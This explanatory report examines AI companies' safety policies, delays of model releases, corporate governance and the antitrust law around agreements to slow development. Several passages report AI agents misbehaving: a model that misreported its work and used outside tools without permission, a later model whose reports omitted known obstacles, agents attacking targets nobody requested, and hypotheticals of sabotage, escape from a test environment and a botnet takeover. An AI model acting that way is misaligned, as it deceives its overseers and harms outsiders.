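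OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) also says that OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". OpenAI promised first to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", which presumably means more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reports that critics singled out this clause.

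OpenAI explained little beyond stating the conditions, but its reasoning seems to be that one more release may add little harm. If criminals can already get help with a cyberattack from a rival's model, OpenAI prevents little harm by refusing to help them. Suppose the rival's release creates a 2% chance of a disastrous attack, and a similar release by OpenAI would raise it to 2.1%. OpenAI's strict safeguards would then prevent only a twentieth as much risk as the rival has already created.

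The argument is much weaker when the danger comes from the model itself. If a rival's agent might sabotage its users' work, a second agent with the same fault adds a second danger. OpenAI's third condition should rule out an adjustment in such a case, but OpenAI itself would decide whether the condition was met. Outsiders could easily check only whether OpenAI had announced the change.

The clause also makes OpenAI's standards depend partly on the least careful developer with a sufficiently dangerous model. This concern is realistic because government testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not block work on cyberattacks. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, but it was still using the existing thresholds on September 1. That day, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* declared Astra the company's first model with Critical cybersecurity capability and said this required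 stronger safeguards.

### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It set levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that these safeguards were meant to keep risk at an acceptable level, and that Anthropic had committed to pausing if it could not meet the requirements. This commitment did not depend on what other companies did.

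In February 2026 Anthropic removed it. Anthropic (2026) explained that tests had turned out too ambiguous to show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, for example, but this did not prove they could help someone build a weapon. Governments had also acted more slowly than the company had hoped, and some later safeguards looked impossible for one company to achieve. A RAND report had found that protecting model weights against the most capable state hackers was not currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

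Competition was part of the reason Anthropic eased its AI safety restrictions. Firstpost reports that Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who thought it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

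In the latest version found of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July 2026, Anthropic promises a delay only in certain circumstances. The promises cover "highly capable" models, which roughly means AI that could replace Anthropic's research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. The table compares them with OpenAI's clause.

| Situation | What the company has written |
|---|---|
| A rival releases a high-risk system with weaker safeguards | OpenAI may relax its own requirements, subject to its conditions |
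| Anthropic has a highly capable model and a clear lead | Anthropic will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
| All competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments | Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it can |
| One competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could afford | Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but may not delay |
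| A careless competitor is close behind | Anthropic makes no promise to delay, but "would strongly consider" it |

Anthropic has promised that when it is ahead, it will delay "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The leader in Armstrong and colleagues' race model behaves in much the same way, since it can take only as much care as its lead allows. But according to Amodei, leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The last row of the table, where Anthropic has promised least, may therefore describe the most likely situation.

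### Whether pausing alone makes things worse

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) gives the main argument for the change. If a careful developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The developer that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

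This example uses invented figures to show what the argument depends on. Two developers are equally likely to be the first to build a very powerful system. The system has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe if the careful developer builds it and a 15% chance if the careless one does, so the overall risk is 10%. A long pause would let the careful developer cut its risk to 2%, but would give the careless one a 90% chance of being first, raising the overall risk to 13.7%.

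If the careless developer changes nothing, the pause raises the overall risk to 13.7%. But if the pause eases the pressure on the careless developer enough that it cuts its own risk to 8%, the overall risk falls to 7.4%. Economic models differ on how much rivals slow down when one company does, and no leading developer has tested this with a long pause. A developer making the argument also assumes that it is the careful one, which most developers probably believe of themselves.

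The history of Anthropic's own policy is some evidence against its pessimism about acting alone. Anthropic credits the policy with making it develop the classifiers that block help with biological and chemical weapons, and with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks within a few months. If rivals copied Anthropic when it made its standards stricter, they might also copy it when it relaxes them. Adopting a framework is a much smaller sacrifice than pausing, though, so their earlier response does not show that they would have joined a pause.

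People also disagree about how firm the old promise was. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, giving his own views in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says Anthropic had warned in every earlier version of the policy that it might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepts that it was easy to get the impression of a binding promise. A commenter on the LessWrong copy replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that it was binding. Even on Karnofsky's account, the promise was weakest when rivals had not made similar commitments, which is when keeping it would have put Anthropic at the greatest competitive disadvantage.

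California's SB 53 does little to make the promises in Anthropic's voluntary policy more binding, because Anthropic uses a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with such laws. Anthropic can therefore promise more in its voluntary policy than the law would hold it to.

### Models that companies held back

AI companies have sometimes held back despite pressure from rivals and investors. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold after the Hugging Face incident in July. Slowing down then was in OpenAI's own interest, because another such incident could have brought lawsuits, regulation and a loss of customers' trust.

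On September 28, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to launch the model within days or weeks, according to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*. The announcement came a day before its annual developer conference, where it has often launched products. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was not always honest about what it had or had not done, and it sometimes went ahead without permission, using outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

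Training that corrects one fault in an agent can make another worse. OpenAI had made GPT-6.1 Astra less likely to give up on tasks. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Jain as saying "there's a trade off" between avoiding such laziness and keeping an agent within its scope. Customers want persistence, so improving the product in this way could make it less safe.

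OpenAI gave up a more capable model and a chance to present it to developers, which is good evidence that its safety staff can stop a launch. But the faults would also have annoyed customers, who do not want an agent that exceeds its instructions or misreports its work. OpenAI was already selling GPT-6 Astra, so it did not have to leave the market to a rival. Withholding a model that customers found flawless but that endangered other people would be more impressive. OpenAI evidently accepted a perhaps milder fault of the same kind in GPT-6.2 Astra, whose reports on its work omitted known obstacles more often than GPT-6 Astra's.

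On November 30, eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced that it was postponing the first stage of training for its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. The delay would last at least six weeks. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no specific incident prompted the decision, and that Amodei promised to extend the delay if safety progress was unsatisfactory in January. He called six weeks substantial in an industry where American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones.

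This delay counts against the view that no leading company will slow down unless its rivals do. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow its development on its own. But the delay's immediate cost was modest, because Anthropic went on selling its existing models, including Fable 5.2, which it had released that month, and a later start to training reduces revenue only when the finished model comes out late. Anthropic could also make up some of the lost time by shortening a later stage, so the date the model goes on sale will be the clearest measure of its restraint.

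Anthropic's shares rose 15.9%, to $106.45, on the day it announced the six-week delay. The rise may have had other causes, such as the long essay on regulation that Amodei published at the same time. But a rise of this size would be surprising if investors had thought the delay would seriously weaken Anthropic's position. Some may have expected to lose more from a serious accident than from a short delay, or thought the announcement would make strict regulation less likely.

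Public caution can also help a company sell shares. Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) observed in September that both companies were warning about AI just as they needed money from the stock market, and described them as seeking public favour and trying to shape their own industry's rules. Anthropic answered that it had called for regulation for several years. OpenAI pointed to its recent pause in training its most advanced models. A pause is better evidence of sincerity than a warning because the company gives something up. Anthropic, by contrast, released a new Opus model ten days after Amodei's September essay in favour of slower development.

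The public record of delays is also incomplete. Companies have good reason to announce a delay that makes them look responsible, and little reason to reveal that they released a model on schedule over the objections of their safety staff. The known cases show that leading developers can tolerate delays of weeks while they have other strong models to sell, but not whether a developer would accept a delay of many months while a rival took its customers.

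### Who can overrule investors

Ordinary shareholders can vote out the directors of a company that sacrifices profit for caution. Anthropic and OpenAI have both limited this power. Each is also a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law requires its directors to balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. This protects directors who delay a profitable model, but it does not oblige them to do so. Only shareholders with a sufficient stake can sue to enforce the balancing duty, so members of the public endangered by a release cannot.

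Anthropic has two further protections. The first is its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the board through special shares that carry no right to profits. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* reported in 2023 that Anthropic was handing control of its board to people who would gain only a limited amount from its success. The second is a single founders' share that carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, however many shares the company sells, so buying every share on the stock market would not be enough to win such a vote.

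Public investors therefore cannot force Anthropic to release a model early or to be careful. It is less clear who can force it to be careful. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust seems designed more for good corporate governance than for AI safety. The trust would gain influence if enough founders left. Fortune reported in October 2026 that the founders' control ends once their holding company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

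Founder control makes a company cautious only if the founders are cautious. Mark Zuckerberg has long held a majority of the votes at Meta, and he has used that control to argue for open models and against restrictions on distillation. Anthropic's founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which reduces their personal interest in the share price. But people who plan to give their wealth to good causes may still want more to give, and those who believe their company is the most careful may think it especially important that it wins.

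Investors also have influence without votes. Google and Amazon hold Anthropic shares without voting rights, but they supply much of its computing power under contracts worth $221 billion. Employees who own shares may leave if the share price falls, and a lower price would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money for future models.

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and kept a nonprofit in charge when it restructured in October 2025. The OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors of the business and can remove them. At the time of the restructuring, the foundation held about 26% of the business and Microsoft about 27%. Under OpenAI's commitments to Delaware's attorney general, directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding safety and security questions. The foundation's safety committee can halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own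 risk thresholds.

On paper this is a stronger safeguard than Anthropic's, because a named body can stop a particular release and directors are told to ignore profit when safety is at stake. But the foundation's wealth is largely its stake in OpenAI, so it has a financial interest in the company's commercial success. Also, when the new structure began, nearly all of the foundation's directors sat on the board of the business they were supposed to supervise.

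OpenAI's history also shows that legal control can fail under pressure. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board, which owed no duty to investors, dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees, many of whom were hoping to sell shares, threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered them jobs. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. The dispute was about trust in Altman rather than a particular release, but a board that tried to stop an important launch might face the same threat, since a model developer is worth little without its researchers.

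### The November statement against Anthropic

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a statement titled "MisAnthropic". The center wrote that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accused the company of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public while retreating from its commitments. According to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*, the signatories included people who want AI to advance more slowly and others who want it to advance faster. Among them were the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Oliver Hart, who won a Nobel prize for work on contracts, including who should control a company when its contracts leave matters open. Co-founders of Hugging Face and xAI also signed, so some of the signatories had business interests in AI.

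The charge about commitments is accurate for the promise to pause, which Anthropic confirmed it had dropped. The critics also objected that Anthropic is pursuing AI that improves itself, a technology it had warned about. Anthropic's prospectus supports this objection, describing a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next. Claude reportedly accounted for more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. The Center also alleged that Anthropic had tried to weaken AI bills in California and New York while publicly supporting regulation.

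Amodei had answered similar criticism in October, in a reply to Nathan Calvin, a critic of a bill that Anthropic had drafted for Congress. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei listed decisions that had hurt the company, including its support for SB 53, strict filtering of biological questions, the delay of Mythos, and its refusal to sell to Chinese companies. Mowshowitz agrees that these decisions hurt Anthropic, but thinks that other considerations forced it to make several of them.

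Amodei's list and the critics' charges can both be correct, because they use different standards. Amodei compares Anthropic's conduct with what a company interested only in profit would have done. The critics ask whether Anthropic can keep the risk from its own models acceptably low. In its original policy, Anthropic promised to meet that second standard whatever its rivals did. Under the current policy, the promise depends on what they do. An investor choosing between AI companies may reasonably care which is the most careful, but people who would be harmed by an accident need to know whether even that company's risk is acceptably low.

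## Agreements to slow down, and antitrust law

Anthropic was free to postpone its next model by six weeks on its own. A delay of a year would cost it far more unless its rivals also waited, and they might not wait without an agreement. But US competition law, known as antitrust law, is meant to prevent deals like this, in which competitors agree to improve their products more slowly.

Many employees of AI companies say their employers cannot slow down alone. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. The statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), describes each company as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Leo Gao of OpenAI, quoted by Shivam in *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*, wrote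 that going slower would help but "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

### Why a pacing agreement resembles a cartel

A cartel is a group of competitors that agree to raise prices or limit output. Its members face a prisoner's dilemma, because each would earn more by breaking the agreement. A pacing agreement, in which rival developers limit how fast they raise their models' capability, has the same structure. Its defenders say that, unlike a cartel, it protects the public from a dangerous technology.

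Suppose two rival companies each spend $2 billion on an extra model this year. Because both do so, neither gains customers or revenue, but customers get $10 billion of extra value. If the companies agree to skip the extra models, they save $4 billion and customers lose $10 billion, so society is $6 billion worse off. If the extra models would also bring a 1% chance of a disaster costing outsiders $1 trillion, the agreement prevents $10 billion of expected harm and leaves society $4 billion better off. If the chance is only 0.1%, the agreement leaves society $5 billion worse off. The companies save $4 billion in every case, so their wish to sign is not evidence that the danger is real.

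### Amodei's three steps

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed such an agreement in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). First, he said AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). Second, he was alarmed by the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objects that Amodei doesn't explain how he reached this forecast, and that OpenAI had deliberately switched off safeguards for the test.

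Amodei thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn from them how a dangerous one might behave. He believes researchers can learn this from today's models, and that an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. He proposes three steps towards gaining that time.

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, continuing access like an employee's. They check whether the company follows its safety practices and report incidents.
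2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic has committed itself only to the first step. Evaluators don't slow anything down themselves, but the second step would depend on them, because no company would trust a rival's promise without a way to check it. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that the second step could limit the computing power used for training, the structure of training runs, or the use of AI to improve AI. For example, a model that could exploit software flaws on its own at a certain rate might have to pass alignment tests before its developer could continue.

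Even the first step has proved difficult. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds that companies have let evaluators in but not given them full employee-like access, partly to hide intellectual property. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* questions the evaluators' independence. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but one of its funders is Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic. Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, which gives Accenture a reason not to upset Anthropic.

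Amodei acknowledged that parts of the second step were "legally challenging". He suggested that the government mediate between the companies or "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*).

### How companies and governments responded

Other company heads backed Amodei within hours, but promised less than he had proposed. Sam Altman said that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now includes xAI, wrote only "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that this is not support for any particular policy. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis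 of Google DeepMind also endorsed a version of the plan.

Altman soon added that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption. Its chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said that the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver to do so (The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Amodei and Lehane may both be right about the law, because talking about safety is much easier to defend than agreeing to limit the pace of AI development.

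President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity "a HOAX", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. Chinese state media were hostile because Amodei had written of slowing China's progress and widening the American lead. China Daily replied that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global". The Global Times accused him of trying to curb China's development and preserve an American monopoly, as Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The third step therefore has little visible support in the United States or China, the two countries it most depends on.

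In a second essay on November 30, Amodei put more weight on legislation. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) lists five principles he proposed for regulation. Developers would have to assess risks when they begin training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release. They would have to accept tests, audits and embedded evaluators. An authority could stop training or release if a model failed to meet safety standards that rise with its capability. After training a much more capable model, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation.

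Anthropic is trying a 14-day version of this wait. If a developer trained a new model every six months, the proposed law would keep its newest model out of such research for a third to half of the time, compared with about 8% of the time under Anthropic's trial.

### What antitrust law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements as illegal *per se*, without examining their effects. These include agreements among competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output. Courts judge most others under the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. Holland & Knight considers this distinction decisive for agreements about the pace of AI development. A joint decision to slow capability development could count as a restriction on output. A court would view a joint investment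 in safety research very differently if each company still set its own schedule.

A company cannot defend an agreement to slow down just by arguing that competition is dangerous. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that bidding on price would lead to cheap and unsafe work. The Court rejected this defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Unsafe engineering can also kill people who never hired the engineer, so the danger AI poses to outsiders does not clearly distinguish an agreement to slow down from that case.

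Companies could try to use the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which reduces the antitrust risk of joint research. Courts judge a venture covered by the Act under the rule of reason, and if its members notify the government in time, a successful plaintiff can recover only actual damages instead of triple damages. If 10 million subscribers each lost $2 a month for a year, the companies would owe $240 million instead of $720 million. But the Act generally does not cover agreements that restrict what members research or sell outside the venture. It could help developers that set up a joint laboratory for safety tests, but probably not developers that agreed to limit their own training runs.

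Companies could also ask the Justice Department for a business-review letter. A company describes what it plans to do, and the department says whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. A favorable letter gives some reassurance but not immunity. According to Mondaq, guidance from antitrust agencies can persuade a court but governs only their own enforcement, so customers and state governments could still sue.

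In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which share responsibility for antitrust law, said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Their statement covered technical details such as signs of an attack and defensive measures, but not prices, output, customers or business plans.

| What developers might do | Likely legal position |
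|---|---|
| Tell one another about jailbreaks, attacks and incidents | Close to what the 2014 statement allows |
| Pay for safety research or tests together | Rule of reason, perhaps with lower damages under the Act |
| Agree on a safety test that models must pass before release | Uncertain, especially if the test keeps out rivals |
| Agree on release dates, computing limits or a maximum capability | Closest to an illegal restriction on output |
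| Slow down separately, without any agreement | Generally lawful |
| Obey a law that imposes the same delay on all of them | Lawful, because they have not made a deal with one another |

Some information belongs in more than one row. If a developer warns its rivals that an unreleased model has broken out of a test environment, the rivals learn about a danger and also how capable the developer's next product will be. The developer could instead report the incident to an evaluator or a government agency, which would pass on only what the others needed to protect themselves. Limiting what rivals learn might also make the race safer, since in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, knowing how close a rival is can lead a team to take more risks.

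*Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that a state government can let AI companies coordinate on safety without breaking federal antitrust law. The Supreme Court accepted a similar idea in 1943, when it upheld a California programme that limited the supply of raisins. The state must clearly adopt the restriction as its own policy and actively supervise it, so simply permitting developers to coordinate would not be enough. A federal law could also override the state's.

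Coordination that is lawful in the United States might still violate competition law elsewhere. Developers that sell in Europe must also obey EU competition law, and Constantin reports that Europe has no equivalent body they could ask for a waiver.

### The lawsuit over the September statements

On September 18, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, SpaceXAI. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they allege that the four companies illegally agreed to improve their products more slowly, which would make subscriptions less valuable. The subscribers want triple damages and a court order to stop the alleged agreement.

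*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the complaint relies on executives' public statements and press reports, not on internal documents. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. They also cite the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking an antitrust risk. This gives companies a reason not to ask publicly whether cooperation is legal, even though a cautious company should ask.

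The plaintiffs do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. They say they object only to a private agreement, not to companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). US law generally protects companies that lobby together for regulation, even if the regulation would hurt their competitors.

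The public statements look like a weak basis for the case. Altman promised to admit evaluators, Musk's statement was only three words long, and neither named a release date or a limit on training. The companies also have not obviously slowed down. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18 (Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026)), and Anthropic and OpenAI released new flagships in November. The plaintiffs would have a stronger case if internal records showed that the companies had privately discussed the pace of development.

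### Officials' doubts about an exemption

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said on September 15 that, in his personal opinion, "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek new regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He thought they were asking for barriers to entry that would protect them from challengers. A month earlier he had called competition among model developers "pretty ferocious" and cited their almost weekly releases as a sign of health (Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026)). Supporters of pacing worry about those frequent releases.

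Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more welcoming. He thought existing law could allow cooperation on safety and offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern. But on September 17 he said none had asked to meet, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. He was also considering whether to update the 2014 cybersecurity guidance to account for AI.

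Two officials from the Biden administration also saw no need for an exemption. Lina Khan, who led the FTC, said existing laws already covered "dangerous, unvetted or defective products". Jonathan Kanter, who led the antitrust division, said AI companies could make safe products without coordinating, and that the law does not prohibit legitimate joint work on safety (Mondaq). This is a good answer to a company that wants to share information about attacks, but a weaker one to Amodei's main worry that a company taking the time to make its product safe may lose to one that doesn't.

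Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that by October 7 AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad antitrust exemption for a coordinated slowdown. Amodei had publicly asked for a narrow one. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse.

Companies also lack general guidance on working with competitors. The Biden administration withdrew the old guidelines in December 2024. The agencies asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026 but had not issued one by the summer, according to AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel*. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reported that most of a group of antitrust experts opposed an exemption but thought guidance would be useful. One expert recommended replying promptly to requests for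 business-review letters, and warned that industries have often used safety as a pretext for standards that limit competition.

### The antitrust criticism of Project Glasswing

Anthropic had already faced antitrust criticism over Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview. According to AI Central, an April 2026 analysis in ProMarket, a competition policy publication, argued that the arrangement could violate Section 1 because members shared sensitive technical information and had access to a model their competitors couldn't buy. The analysis added that AI companies had previously exaggerated security risks to justify restricting access.

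A company may generally choose its own customers, so Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview is hard to challenge on its own. An antitrust case would be stronger if members had helped decide who else could join, because a security company in the project could then have kept out a rival that needed the model to find flaws. No published evidence shows that this happened. The information members shared seems close to what the 2014 statement allows, as long as they shared only vulnerabilities and repairs.

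AI Central raises a broader concern about shared safety tests. A company that helps set the threshold for release can influence whether a competitor's model passes. An independent body could set the threshold instead, but developers know the most about the models, so they would probably still advise it.

### Relief from a race, or a barrier to newcomers

Companies may call for regulation because they want relief from a race that none of them can leave on its own, as in the Chicago model, where companies race for a prize with negative value. Or they may want regulatory capture, which means shaping rules to serve the industry that the rules are supposed to restrain. Il Foglio makes the second argument, reasoning that Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators raises only its own costs, but a government requirement to do the same would raise its rivals' costs too. The economist Bruce Yandle called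 alliances between moral and self-interested supporters of a regulation "Bootleggers and Baptists", because Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, while bootleggers supported them because the bans increased their sales.

Both explanations predict that leading companies will ask for rules that bind their competitors, so the request alone doesn't favor either one. But companies that want relief should care most about binding their strongest rivals and accept strict checks on themselves. Companies that want barriers should prefer fixed costs that small firms can't afford and rules that open-weight developers can't meet. They should also want something in return, such as protection from lawsuits and from stricter state laws.

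Parts of Anthropic's programme fit the first explanation better. Its June 2026 framework would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research (The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*). This would exempt most startups. In his second essay on pacing, Amodei also said that federal law should let states set stricter rules in most areas, and that complying with it should not protect a company from liability. A company mainly seeking legal protection would be unlikely to ask for either.

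The thresholds still leave a burden on serious challengers. If the required audits cost $20 million a year, they would take 4% of revenue at a company with $500 million in annual revenue, but only 0.03% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026. A startup that spent $1 billion a year on research would have to pay for the audits even if it had no revenue, and few smaller companies could hope to reach the frontier. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, objected that "a small group of commercially aligned companies" should not write the rules behind a waiver.

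Not all newcomers share Gomez's view. John Schulman, chief scientist of the startup Thinking Machines, signed the July statement and said he would like developers to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved. But the signatories asked only for the tools to slow down, so signing did not commit them to accepting any particular rule.

Companies' actions give some support to both explanations. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) mentions reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together in April against Chinese copying, months before Amodei asked for a waiver. They moved quickly on a problem that threatened their revenue. But sharing details about attackers is also legally safer than agreeing to slow down, so this doesn't show they cared less about safety.

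Several of the proposals would serve both motives.

| Proposal | How it could ease the race | How it could protect leading companies |
|---|---|---|
| Antitrust exemption | Rivals could agree to wait | They could save on upgrades and shut others out |
| Compulsory evaluators | Each company could trust that others were keeping their promises | Challengers would face another fixed cost |
| Power to block or withdraw models | A careless rival could not rush ahead | Nobody can withdraw open weights, so a regulator might forbid them from the start |
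| Tighter controls on chips for China | American companies would have more time to slow down | Makers of cheap open-weight models would fall further behind |
| A 60 to 90 day wait | The newest models would speed up research less | Little, because it mainly holds back the leaders |
| Keeping liability and state laws | Companies would still pay for some of the harm they cause | Little, because the leaders would also have to pay |

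Congress could write an antitrust exemption that is useful for safety but less useful to a cartel. The exemption could cover only specified limits on training or on the use of AI in research, and expire unless Congress renewed it. It could also forbid participants from discussing prices or customers, require an official to attend their meetings, and admit newcomers and open-weight developers. A company that wanted relief from the pressure to keep up with competitors would lose little by accepting these conditions, so a refusal would be good evidence that it had another motive.

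A company's support for the waiting period might also change if it fell behind. It would have little reason to continue its support if it had only wanted to protect its lead, but if it feared the race, it would still want the leader to wait. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei made his proposal when Anthropic was arguably winning. His support for pacing has therefore not yet been tested by Anthropic falling behind.
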